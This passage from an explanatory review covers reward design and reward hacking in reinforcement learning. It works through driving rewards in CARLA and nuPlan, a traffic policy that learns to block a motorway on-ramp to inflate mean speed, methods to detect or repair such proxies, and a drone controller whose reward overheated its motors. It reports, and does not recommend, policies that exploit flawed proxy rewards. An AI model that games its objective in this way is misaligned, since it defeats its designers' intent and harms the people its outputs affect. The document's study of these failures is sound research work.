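RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current time step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 for a minor fault, such as speeding, and equals 1 if the car does not commit that fault. The symbol ∏ means that the p factors are multiplied together. T is the deduction for a serious fault that ends the drive. It is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 for leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying 30 metres from the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds. Even when T is 0, the car can earn nothing from the rest of the route.

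Take a car on a 1 km route, travelling at 9 m/s (32.4 km/h) where the limit is 30 km/h. In a tenth of a second it covers 0.9 metres, so RC is 0.09. The speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h above the limit, and is 0.7 here. The car is a fifth of the way from the lane centre to the lane marking, which gives a factor of 0.8. A one-second forecast also predicts a collision with the vehicle ahead, which gives a factor of 0.5. The reward for this step is

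0.09 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.025.

Without the faults, the reward would be 0.09. If the car hit the other vehicle during this step, T would be 1, the reward would be −0.975 and the drive would end. A stationary car completes none of the route, so it earns 0 whether the light is red or green.

Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles. The total reward is finite, since each route is worth only 100 points. The formula should reward only outcomes, as textbooks advise. The best possible drive under the reward should also be the best under the benchmark's score.

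The formula does not fully meet the second principle, because the factor for distance from the lane centre is shaping. Jaeger and colleagues included it since policies trained without it still drove, but ignored the lanes and looked unnatural.

The reward also fails the audit's crash comparison, because a car that drives half the route perfectly and then crashes earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. On a 1 km route, driving outscores parking as long as the car averages more than 10 metres between crashes. The 1-point deduction is deliberately small, so that policies early in training do not learn to stay parked. Most of the points lost in a crash are those for the rest of the route, so a policy that can finish still has a strong incentive not to crash.

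### Larger batches and a possible trap

Jaeger and colleagues tested both rewards on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, each 1 to 2 km long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, and a perfect drive scores 100.

Training with either reward used PPO, a common learning algorithm that collects driving experience and adjusts the policy on one portion of it, called a mini-batch, at a time. Larger mini-batches make it easier to divide training among many simulators and processors.

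| Reward | Mini-batch 256 | Mini-batch 1,024 | Mini-batch 16,384, 300 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 | Not reported |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 | 64 |

With the mini-batch of 1,024, the Roach reward produced a policy that did not drive on many routes. A car standing in its lane scores well on position and heading and loses only part of the speed reward. Accelerating before it has learned to steer can lower its score. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would score much higher. By the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

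To explain the effect of batch size, Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth out learning and make it more likely to get stuck. Small batches give noisier estimates of which change would help, and the noise may help a policy escape a local optimum. The experiments do not rule out the simpler explanation that the policy just needed longer to train, since batches four times as large allow only a quarter as many adjustments for the same amount of driving.

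### How much of the gain came from simplicity

At the original batch size, the simple reward scored 13 points lower. When each reward uses its better batch size, the reward itself gives CaRL only a small advantage, 38 to 34, with standard deviations between training runs of 3 and 7 points.

The much larger gap that Jaeger and colleagues emphasise, 64 against 22, has several causes. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and better settings alone raised that to 34. The final CaRL also has a revised network and a wider view, which extends 78 metres ahead instead of 30. With these changes it scored 31 after 10 million samples and 64 after 300 million. The best argument for the simple reward is that it kept working as training grew. Without a 300-million-sample run of Roach, nobody knows how much of the final gap is due to the reward.

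*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later also found that this reward needs a lot of experience. Shi and colleagues used it to improve a camera-based policy that had first learned by imitating expert drives. Imitation alone scored 18.43 on longest6 v2. Further training on the reward lowered the score to 12.72 in a run of 10 million samples, but raised it to 25.31 and 39.89 in runs of 40 million and 100 million. The larger runs also used larger batches, so the results do not show whether batch size or the number of samples mattered more. The best version succeeded on only a quarter of the routes.

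CaRL also did not beat PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written driving rules, which scored 73 on the same routes. PDM-Lite had privileged information about which dangerous situations were coming, and special rules for some of them. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such rules for the full variety of real traffic. CaRL drove 31 per cent faster on average but had more collisions and sometimes missed motorway exits.

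Choosing the penalties still took judgement. Jaeger and colleagues had to decide which faults end a drive, which reduce its reward, and for how long. Driving too close to another vehicle halves the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. In principle, a car could stop until the penalty expired and then complete the route for full reward, but discounting removes most of the incentive, because a point earned 50 seconds later counts for less than a hundredth of a point earned now. They also chose lenient comfort limits, because CARLA has no human reference values for its vehicles, and they warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

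The benchmark's score is itself imperfect. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that the driving score can fall as a car completes more of a long route, even if its infraction rate stays the same. Suppose a car commits one infraction in each quarter of a route, and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.65. Its score is 50 × 0.65² ≈ 21 halfway along and 100 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 18 at the end. A perfect drive still scores highest, but a policy that cannot drive perfectly can score better by stopping early.

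### When adding terms worked better

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. Serious faults, such as a collision, reduce it to zero. CaRL scored 91.3 when other road users repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when other cars reacted to it. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1.

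The simple reward needed a change to work in nuPlan. A nuPlan test continues after the car has finished its route, when it can no longer gain reward or lose any by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies then drove aggressively, favouring quick progress over avoiding collisions. They added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 available points and left 40 for the original reward. A parked car therefore earns 60 points, and a car that crashes halfway earns about 50. The bonus happens to correct the ranking of these two cars, which the CARLA version gets wrong, but it does so by rewarding a car for standing still.

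Jaeger and colleagues got their best nuPlan results by partly abandoning the simple formula. They added terms for time to collision, speed and comfort to the progress term, using the same weights as nuPlan's own score, and doubled the training to 1 billion samples. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1 in the two kinds of traffic, beating PDM-Closed in both. In preliminary CARLA experiments, however, the same kind of reward did worse, because a stationary car got full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. This is less of a problem in nuPlan, partly because its cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so even an untrained policy cannot avoid driving.

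The top nuPlan scores are close together. Gigaflow's policy, trained on about a thousand times as many samples, scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, and *Mosaic* (2026) still treated it as the leading learned method. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports 90.0 in replayed traffic for a textbook planner that chooses paths with its own hand-written costs. The rankings also depend on how the simulator models other drivers. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), which changes nuPlan's model of reactive traffic, learned planners performed clearly better.

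A reward that matches a benchmark's score also omits whatever the score omits. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied planners optimised for such scores, though not CaRL itself. One widely used score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The researchers built 42 pairs of otherwise similar paths, with one path in each pair going the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres, and the paired paths scored almost the same. After reinforcement learning, two versions of a planner called ReCogDrive scored higher but complied less with the direction of traffic. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so optimising for the score does not always reduce compliance.

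Zhu and colleagues found that a planner's nuPlan score rose after reinforcement learning, even though its sharpest changes in acceleration got worse. The comfort term records only whether the motion stays within fixed limits, so it misses changes inside them. Some gains also depended on how the simulator moved the car. Three of five planners improved when a simulated controller followed their planned paths, but got worse when the car moved exactly as planned.

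### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

Multiplying by penalties still produces a single number, so fast progress can make up for some bad driving. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives separate and ranks them: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The policy estimates a range of possible returns for each action under each objective. It compares the actions on safety first and uses the next objective only to choose between actions that are about equal.

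Without the allowance for "about equal", the ranking could keep the car stopped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safety scores are −0.02 for waiting, −0.05 for edging forward and −0.60 for accelerating. With a tolerance of 0.2, the policy rules out accelerating and treats the other two as equally safe. If they are also about equal on risk and lane keeping, the policy chooses edging forward because it makes more progress. With no tolerance, it would choose waiting because that has the best safety score.

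Abouelazm and colleagues tested this at CARLA junctions without traffic lights, against a similar learner trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked objectives | Collisions, ranked objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 35.3% |

The ranked version was clearly better but still far from safe, and the results come from only three training runs per method. Ranking also still requires tuning, because the designer has fewer weights to choose but must now choose an order, a tolerance and a method of comparison. In the densest traffic, raising the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the success rate from 63.7 to 45.5 per cent. When the researchers kept the ranking but reduced each range of returns to a single number before comparing actions, the success rate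 fell below that of the weighted sum.

### How the reward changes a policy's attention

A reward can also affect which parts of a scene a policy uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies with the same network design and training data but different rewards. The basic reward penalised only collisions, driving off the road and running red lights. The minimal reward added terms for progress and staying on the route. The complete reward also covered comfort, speeding and time to collision.

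The networks use attention, which gives the parts of the input weights that add up to 1. The planned route received 7.1 per cent of the attention under the basic reward, 33.5 per cent under the minimal reward and 16.4 per cent under the complete one. The policy with the complete reward also gave more attention to other vehicles during calm periods in 16 of the 26 scenarios suitable for that comparison. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for a short time to collision, but the complete reward also added the comfort and speeding terms, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

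The paper proposes using attention to check whether a reward has the intended effect, but the evidence is still thin. It covers the basic policy in only three scenarios, and the three policies had nearly the same overall accuracy, between 96.7 and 97.4 per cent. Attention weights also do not necessarily explain a policy's decisions. In the 50 scenarios used to compare the other two policies, the one with the complete reward gave more attention to other vehicles but crashed or left the road eight times, while the one with the minimal reward never did.

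## A traffic reward that blocked a motorway on-ramp, and its repair

Many of the Roach policies that waited at green lights stopped doing so once they had learned to drive. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the opposite pattern in a simulated motorway merge, where small neural networks learned to merge but larger ones learned to stop a car on the on-ramp and leave it there. Other researchers have since used the same task to test ways to prevent or repair this behaviour.

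### Fast traffic and a stuck car

The simulator models traffic on small road networks. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. A learned policy controls the rest. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets how hard each controlled car accelerates or brakes.

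Pan and colleagues wanted short average commutes without much acceleration. In the proxy reward, they replaced commute time with the mean speed of all the cars. The two measures seem interchangeable because people who travel faster usually arrive sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the motorway and 2 are joining it. If the motorway cars slow to 25 m/s to let in the other two, which are doing 20 m/s, the mean speed is

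(20 × 25 + 2 × 20) / 22 = 24.5 m/s.

If the two cars stop on the ramp instead, the motorway cars can do 30 m/s, and the mean speed is

(20 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 22 = 27.3 m/s.

Blocking the ramp therefore earns more reward. A stopped car lowers mean speed by the same amount whether it has been waiting for ten seconds or an hour, but its commute time keeps growing. Over a 1 km stretch, the average journey takes about 41 seconds if the cars merge. If the two ramp cars are still waiting after ten minutes, the average is already about 85 seconds, even though the other 20 cars have each saved nearly 7 seconds. A short wait could still be worthwhile, because the average commute improves if the ramp cars finish within about 117 seconds.

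The incentive to block the ramp also depends on how many cars are on the motorway. With 8 cars instead of 20, merging and blocking give the same mean speed, 24 m/s, and with fewer than 8, merging scores higher. A designer who tested this reward on a quiet road might never see the fault. They could find it by comparing the two outcomes on paper, as Knox and colleagues did with a crash and a parked car, but only if someone had already thought of a blocked ramp.

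### Weights, concepts and scope

Pan and colleagues sort the errors in a proxy into three types. One is misweighting, where the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In the traffic task, the penalty for acceleration stands in for carbon emissions. Suppose a burst of acceleration saves time worth 2 points and causes emissions worth 5. The true reward discourages the burst, but a proxy with a tenth of the proper emissions penalty subtracts only 0.5 points for the emissions and so encourages it.

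An ontological error occurs when the proxy measures the same idea as the true reward but uses a different quantity. Mean speed and average commute time are both reasonable measures of congestion, and the blocked ramp resulted from rewarding mean speed instead of commute time.

A scope error occurs when the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways because monitoring every road would cost too much. Its traffic policy may then push congestion onto unmonitored local streets.

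They tested four traffic proxies, which cover all three types.

| Traffic proxy | Type of error | Did true performance fall? | Was there a sudden shift with network size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Mean speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

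The type of error does not determine how much damage it does, since only one of the two misweighted proxies caused harm. A wrong weight matters only if the vehicles can drive in a way that exploits it. Across their experiments, Pan and colleagues found that proxies very highly correlated with the true reward did not lead to reward hacking, but weaker positive correlations did not prevent it.

### Larger networks and sudden shifts

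The experiments covered nine proxies in four simulated tasks. Besides traffic, the tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the video game Riverraid. The researchers trained networks of many sizes on each proxy and then scored them with the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest.

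Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a particular network size as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these phase transitions. Three were in the traffic tasks and the fourth was in the pandemic task. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the larger network imposed them before there were clear signs of infection.

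In the merging task, small networks slowed the other cars slightly to let the ramp car join, but larger ones stopped the ramp car. A team that tested the mean-speed reward on a small network would see sensible merging, and might not foresee the problem at the next size up even after testing several small networks. The policy that Pan and colleagues chose as a trustworthy example for this task had a single hidden layer of four units.

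The researchers also varied how capable the policies were in ways other than changing network size. In a traffic task, they varied the precision of the policy's control by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, they varied the length of training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then declined. The count of five harmful proxies excludes this one because it did no harm when the researchers varied network size, so the count depends on how they tested the proxies.

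The results do not show that every large network hacks its reward. To build a test for bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases. Of the 23 labelled policies trained to maximise mean speed at the merge, 7 were problematic.

The test was meant for situations where nobody can measure the true reward often enough to notice a fall. A detector takes a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and compares its choices with those of an unknown policy in the same situations. It flags the unknown policy if the choices differ a lot. Pan and colleagues measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. For the mean-speed reward, two detectors that averaged the differences over a drive did so 53 and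 55 per cent of the time, and a third, which used the range of the differences, did so 71 per cent of the time. The averaging detectors reached 89 per cent on a traffic bottleneck, but none of the three was reliable on every task.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Two later groups reproduced the blocked ramp. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both started with a network that already imitated the Intelligent Driver Model. Training on the proxy still turned human-like merging into a blocked ramp, so the behaviour can arise even when the starting policy can already drive. Both groups used only one network size for this task, four hidden layers of 512 units, so neither tested the sudden shift with network size.

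The later work also changed the true objective in the insulin task. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's medical risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the view of a patient who cannot easily afford care. Laidlaw and colleagues treated cost as the proxy and health as the true reward, as did Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The same policy could count as reward hacking in one version and good treatment in the other, so the original tally of five harmful proxies also depends on whose objective the researchers chose.

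Two studies also report opposite correlations between mean speed and the true reward. The results are compatible, because a correlation can change when the driving changes. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true rewards over 30 drives by each policy they studied, and the mean-speed merge was the only case they tested with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in their version of the merge, but they measured it at individual moments of human-like driving, when higher speeds usually go with shorter commutes. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic data would find that it worked well.

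### Keeping the policy close to human driving

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of a reasonable proxy on this point. They argue that people who write a reward have some typical behaviour in mind, and choose a formula that works for it. The definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A reward is a correlated proxy if, across the situations and actions that come up when the base policy drives, it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward:

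ρ = average of [(r̂ − mean of r̂)/σ_r̂] × [(r − mean of r)/σ_r].

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, r is the true reward, and each σ is a standard deviation, all measured on the base policy's driving. The definition does not limit how much the two rewards can differ in situations the base policy never reaches.

Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Blocking the ramp qualifies because it makes commutes far longer than human-like driving would. A mediocre policy that still does better than human-like driving is not reward hacking.

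Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the correlation measured on their driving provides almost no evidence about what happens when a car does. The remedy is to train on the proxy but penalise the policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that explains why this works. Let μ_π be the share of time that policy π spends in each combination of situation and action, giving less weight to later moments, and let μ_base be the same for the base policy. The distance between the two is

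χ² = Σ μ_π²/μ_base − 1,

which is 0 when the shares are identical. If J is the average reward per time step, with the same weighting, then

[J_r(π) − J_r(base)]/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) × {[J_r̂(π) − J_r̂(base)]/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)}.

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can observe during training. The right side is the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. If the right side is positive, the true reward must have improved too.

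In an invented example, the correlation is 0.8, the base policy has a car stopped on the ramp 1 per cent of the time, and everything else is treated as a single situation. A new policy that has a car stopped there 2 per cent of the time has a χ² of about 0.01, so the penalty is only 0.06. If the new policy has a car stopped there half the time, χ² is about 24 and the penalty is about 3, so the proxy would have to improve by about 3 standard deviations before the bound could guarantee that commutes had not become worse. If the base policy never had a car stopped on the ramp, the bound would give no guarantee for any policy that did.

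Laidlaw and colleagues maximise J_r̂(π) − λ√χ². The theory suggests setting the penalty strength λ to σ_r̂√(1 − ρ²), so a proxy with a higher correlation needs a weaker penalty. Because they cannot calculate the time shares directly in a complex simulator, they train a second network to distinguish moments of the new policy's driving from moments of the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the shares.

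Chatbot developers often use a simpler penalty, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. In driving, small differences in action can add up. A car that brakes slightly harder than a human would at every step can end up stationary. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalising differences in actions cannot in general guarantee an improvement over the base policy.

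They tested both kinds of penalty on the merge. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, using the best penalty strength for each method. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
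| True reward | −0.93 |

The penalty removed the hacking and closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The simpler penalty on actions did almost as well in this task. Comparing situations had a much larger advantage in the insulin task, where the penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy.

How well the method works depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. The best result came with λ = 0.00004. Halving it gave a similar median, −1.35, but the standard deviation between runs rose to about 30, which suggests some runs had returned to blocking the ramp. Halving it again brought the median down to −54.35. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. But a cautious choice would still have worked here, since the largest value their formula allows,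 about 0.0002, gave −1.85, which is worse than the best result but better than the base policy.

### Planning for the worst matching reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this method still relies heavily on one proxy. Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with mean speed. One might be commute time, while another might give more weight to smooth driving. Their method considers every reward with the assumed correlation and looks for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of them:

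maximise over π the minimum over r of J_r(π).

This looks like an endless search, but the minimum has an exact formula. Let P be the policy's improvement in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The worst possible improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²).

The formula subtracts P² from χ² because part of any departure from human driving directly produces the higher proxy reward, and the known correlation already limits how harmful that part can be. The penalty applies to the rest of the departure, where the unknown true reward could be as low as the correlation allows.

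The formula and the earlier bound are both positive, and so certify an improvement, when P is greater than √((1 − ρ²)χ²). In the invented example, this threshold is about 3 standard deviations for a policy that blocks the ramp half the time. The two methods rank policies differently, and the difference grows as the correlation weakens. The robust formula weights its penalty, relative to the proxy gain, by √(1 − ρ²)/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the value Liu and colleagues used for traffic, this weight is about 3.2, compared with 0.95 in the earlier method.

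A policy prepared for every possible reward may be too cautious, since some of those rewards are absurd. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a second version of their method, which assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the traffic task, the proxy combined speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and the true reward used commute time instead of speed. For a given policy, the method finds the weights under which that policy would perform worst. These weights show a designer which features make the policy most vulnerable, but the designer has to know the right features. The second version lost some of its advantage when Liu and colleagues evaluated the policies using features of the true reward that had been missing in training.

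Both versions had better worst-case returns than the earlier method, and their true returns were competitive with that method's. The gain in robustness is therefore clearer than any gain on the actual commute objective. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's implementation trained the second network too little to estimate the time shares accurately, so policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training that network more thoroughly reduced the problem even without the new formula.

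The robust method still needs a value for ρ, and calculating it would require the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but each value of ρ defines a different set of possible rewards, so the worst-case returns are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ.

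### Turning choices between drives into a reward

Keeping close to a trusted policy leaves the faulty reward unchanged. Another approach is to correct the reward through preference learning, in which people choose between two drives, such as one where every car merges and one where two cars never leave the ramp.

Preference learning needs a model of how a person's choices relate to the reward, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If drives τ₁ and τ₂ have returns r(τ₁) and r(τ₂), the probability that the person prefers the first is

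P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))).

If the returns are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 point raises it to 73 per cent, and a difference of 2.2 points to 90 per cent. The model therefore allows for mistakes and makes them most common when two drives are nearly as good as each other. To learn a reward, a program adjusts the reward function until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the loss

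L_pref = −Σ log P(preferred drive beats the other).

The choices only provide information about differences between the drives' scores, because adding 100 points to every drive would leave all the probabilities unchanged. They also don't directly show which moments made a drive good, so the program has to infer this from many comparisons. Learning a reward from scratch this way can take a large number of judgements, which are expensive to collect.

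### Adding a correction to the proxy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce the amount that has to be learned by keeping the hand-written reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction g to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r̂_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction, g, is a neural network whose output starts at zero. If the proxy reward is correct for most driving and wrong only for stopping on the ramp, g has to change the reward in only a few kinds of situation.

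In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, then collects drives from that policy and from a reference policy. A person chooses the better drive in each pair. The method fits g to all the choices collected so far and uses the corrected reward to train the next policy. In the traffic task, the reference policy had learned from a few demonstrations by the Intelligent Driver Model. The first round would compare a blocked ramp with ordinary merging, which exposes the fault immediately. If both drives came from the trained policy, the person might have to choose between two blocked ramps.

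Those choices alone don't determine how to change the reward. In the earlier example, the proxy gives the blocked ramp 27.3 and merging 24.5. If we treat these averages as the returns of two short drives, the proxy implies only a 6 per cent chance that a person would prefer merging under the Bradley–Terry model. Lowering the blocked drive's return by 5 points, to 22.3, would raise that chance to 90 per cent, and so would raising the merging drive's return by 5 points. But the second change would reward the policy for copying the reference driver, who may not drive particularly well.

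Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the first change by adding two terms to the usual loss:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref is the loss above, calculated with the corrected reward. The other terms depend on whether the original proxy ranked a pair in the same order as the person:

- L⁺ is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that the proxy ranked correctly. It discourages changes to either drive.
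- L⁻ is the average of g(preferred drive)² over the pairs that it ranked wrongly. It discourages changes to the better drive, so the correction falls mainly on the worse one.

In the merging example, lowering the blocked drive by 5 points adds nothing to L⁻, while raising the merging drive by 5 adds 25. The design suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most known cases of reward hacking involve such proxies. To allow for other errors, the method reduces the weight of both extra terms as it collects more pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly.

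The proxy can rank a pair of drives correctly while giving both the wrong reward, so L⁺ can preserve an error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example in which the first correction produces a policy better than the reference. The proxy's rankings then match every new choice, so the method makes no further changes and never finds the best policy. The researchers also prove that, under strong assumptions including error-free judgements, the policy will be at least as good as the reference once another round no longer changes it. It may still not be the best available, as in the example.

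### How well the repair worked

In the traffic task, each round compared 19 drives from the trained policy with 19 from the reference policy, giving 361 pairs. Policies trained with the repaired reward outperformed the reference. The reward also remained useful when the researchers trained new policies for longer and from different random starting points. Longer training is an important test because a repair could move the fault to a behaviour that policies find only with more training. In the insulin task, much longer training eventually made the results worse.

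Performance was largely unchanged when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised network, so the reference did not have to be good. This is an advantage over the penalty methods, which keep a policy close to its reference even when the reference is poor. In the main experiments, repairing the reward also worked better than training on the original proxy reward with such a penalty.

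The evidence that repairing a reward is better than learning one from scratch is weaker for traffic than for the other three tasks. After the first two updates, the two approaches performed about equally well at the merge. The researchers later ran more tests, bringing the total to nine runs per method. In the other tasks, their method significantly outperformed each of four competing preference-learning methods in at least one round. In traffic, it did not do so against all four, but none of them significantly outperformed it, and from the second round onwards its average was at least as high as theirs.

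Some parts of the method also mattered less in traffic. Removing only L⁺ or only L⁻ did no harm, but removing both made the results worse and less stable. Other repair methods could match the method's efficiency when they used the same loss, even though they chose different pairs of drives to compare. The merge fault may be easy to correct once a few judgements have exposed it.

A program that knew the true reward, rather than a person, chose between the drives in each pair, using the Bradley–Terry model. This made the experiments practical. At half a minute per pair, a person would need about three hours for a single traffic round, although its 361 pairs contain only 38 different drives. But it also meant that the learning method assumed exactly the right model of the judge, and real people may choose differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that, for short clips, people's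 choices depend more on how far the driving falls short of the best possible than on the total reward in the clip. They used complete drives partly to reduce this mismatch, although this made it harder to work out which moments were at fault.

They tested noisier judgements only in a small grid-world, where a robot waters tomatoes. Performance held up when they increased the noise slightly but fell when they doubled it. With doubled noise, a pair previously judged correctly 90 per cent of the time was judged correctly only 75 per cent of the time. The method also failed to reach near-optimal performance there when it started from a random reward, so it needs a proxy that already contains some useful knowledge of the task. A later section covers experiments with real drivers' ratings and takeovers, which deal with the harder problem of people who tire, disagree and change their minds.

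## A drone flight controller that overheated its motors

This case involved a real racing drone, whereas the blocked on-ramp and the cars waiting at green lights existed only in simulation. In 2019, researchers at Boston University trained a flight controller in a simulator and then installed it on the drone. The pilot reported precise, smooth handling, but the motors became so hot that the team had to let them cool between flights.

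### What a flight controller does

An autopilot has an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop works out how the drone should turn to follow a route, and the inner loop, which is the low-level flight controller, sets the power of each motor to make the drone turn that way. When a person flies the drone, the pilot's stick inputs replace the outer loop's commands, but the inner loop is still necessary.

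In this work, each command gives three target rotation speeds: roll (tipping sideways), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and yaw (turning left or right). A gyroscope measures the actual speeds, and the attitude tracking error is the difference:

e = target rotation speed − measured rotation speed.

If the pilot asks for a roll of 200 degrees per second and the drone is rolling at 190, the roll error is 10 degrees per second.

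Most drones handle this with a PID controller, which adds together corrections based on the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer has to set the strength of each correction. If the corrections are too strong, the controller overshoots, then overshoots again when it tries to correct, so the motors oscillate.

In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) replaced the PID controller with a small neural network. For each of the four motors, the network outputs a share of full power between 0 and 1, and the firmware then adds the pilot's throttle. The researchers found that a reward based only on tracking error produced networks that behaved like a PID controller whose corrections were too strong. Such corrections change the motors' power rapidly, which draws large currents through the windings. The heat can destroy the insulation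 on the wires and short-circuit the motor.

They therefore rewarded small changes in motor output. They also rewarded low output, because the simulator held the drone by its centre, so it could rotate but not move. A drone held this way stays still whether its four motors all run at 5 per cent or 80 per cent, but a free drone at 80 per cent would shoot upwards.

Koch and colleagues needed several attempts to get a smooth signal. When they penalised the number of oscillations but not their size, the output could become a slow square wave, with fewer but large swings.

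The first version of the controller could fly rolls and flips in gusts of more than 30 miles per hour. Its average error was about 3 degrees per second in simulation and 15 in flight. The simulated drone was a modified version of the Iris, a 1,282-gram camera drone, while the real drone, NF1, weighed 432 grams. Koch then built a detailed model of NF1, measured its motors on a test stand and revised the reward (*Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

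### Five terms and a billion-point penalty

The revised reward adds five terms at every step. The table follows the version given later in *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020).

| Term | Points | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | −100 × the largest change in any motor's output since the last step | Oscillation |
| Low output | 1,000 × (1 − average output), but only while the error is below a threshold | Wasted power |
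| Progress | Previous error − current error | Poor tracking |
| Overdriving | −1,000,000,000 × the amount by which outputs exceed 1 | Runaway rotation |
| Idle motors | −1,000,000,000 for each motor at zero when the target is not zero | Doing nothing |

Each term has a sensible purpose. Koch found, for example, that without the overdriving penalty the simulated drone kept spinning faster. The idle penalty exists because a quadrotor needs at least two motors to carry out a commanded rotation. Koch describes applying it only when more than two motors are off, which is more lenient than the version in the table.

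The problem is that the reward's terms differ greatly in size. Suppose the error falls from 12 to 10 degrees per second, which is within the threshold, while the motors average 20 per cent power and the largest change in a motor's power is 5 percentage points. The drone earns 2 points for progress and 800 for low output, and loses 5 for the change, for a total of 797. If the network commands 101 per cent power from one motor, the drone loses 10 million points, about as many as it would earn in 12,500 such steps.

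The smoothness penalty is weak by comparison. Swinging a motor from 10 to 90 per cent power reduces the reward by 80 points. The penalty is the same if all four motors swing that far, because only the largest change counts. The network can recover those 80 points by lowering its average output by 8 percentage points, but lower output brings the motors closer to zero, where the billion-point penalty applies.

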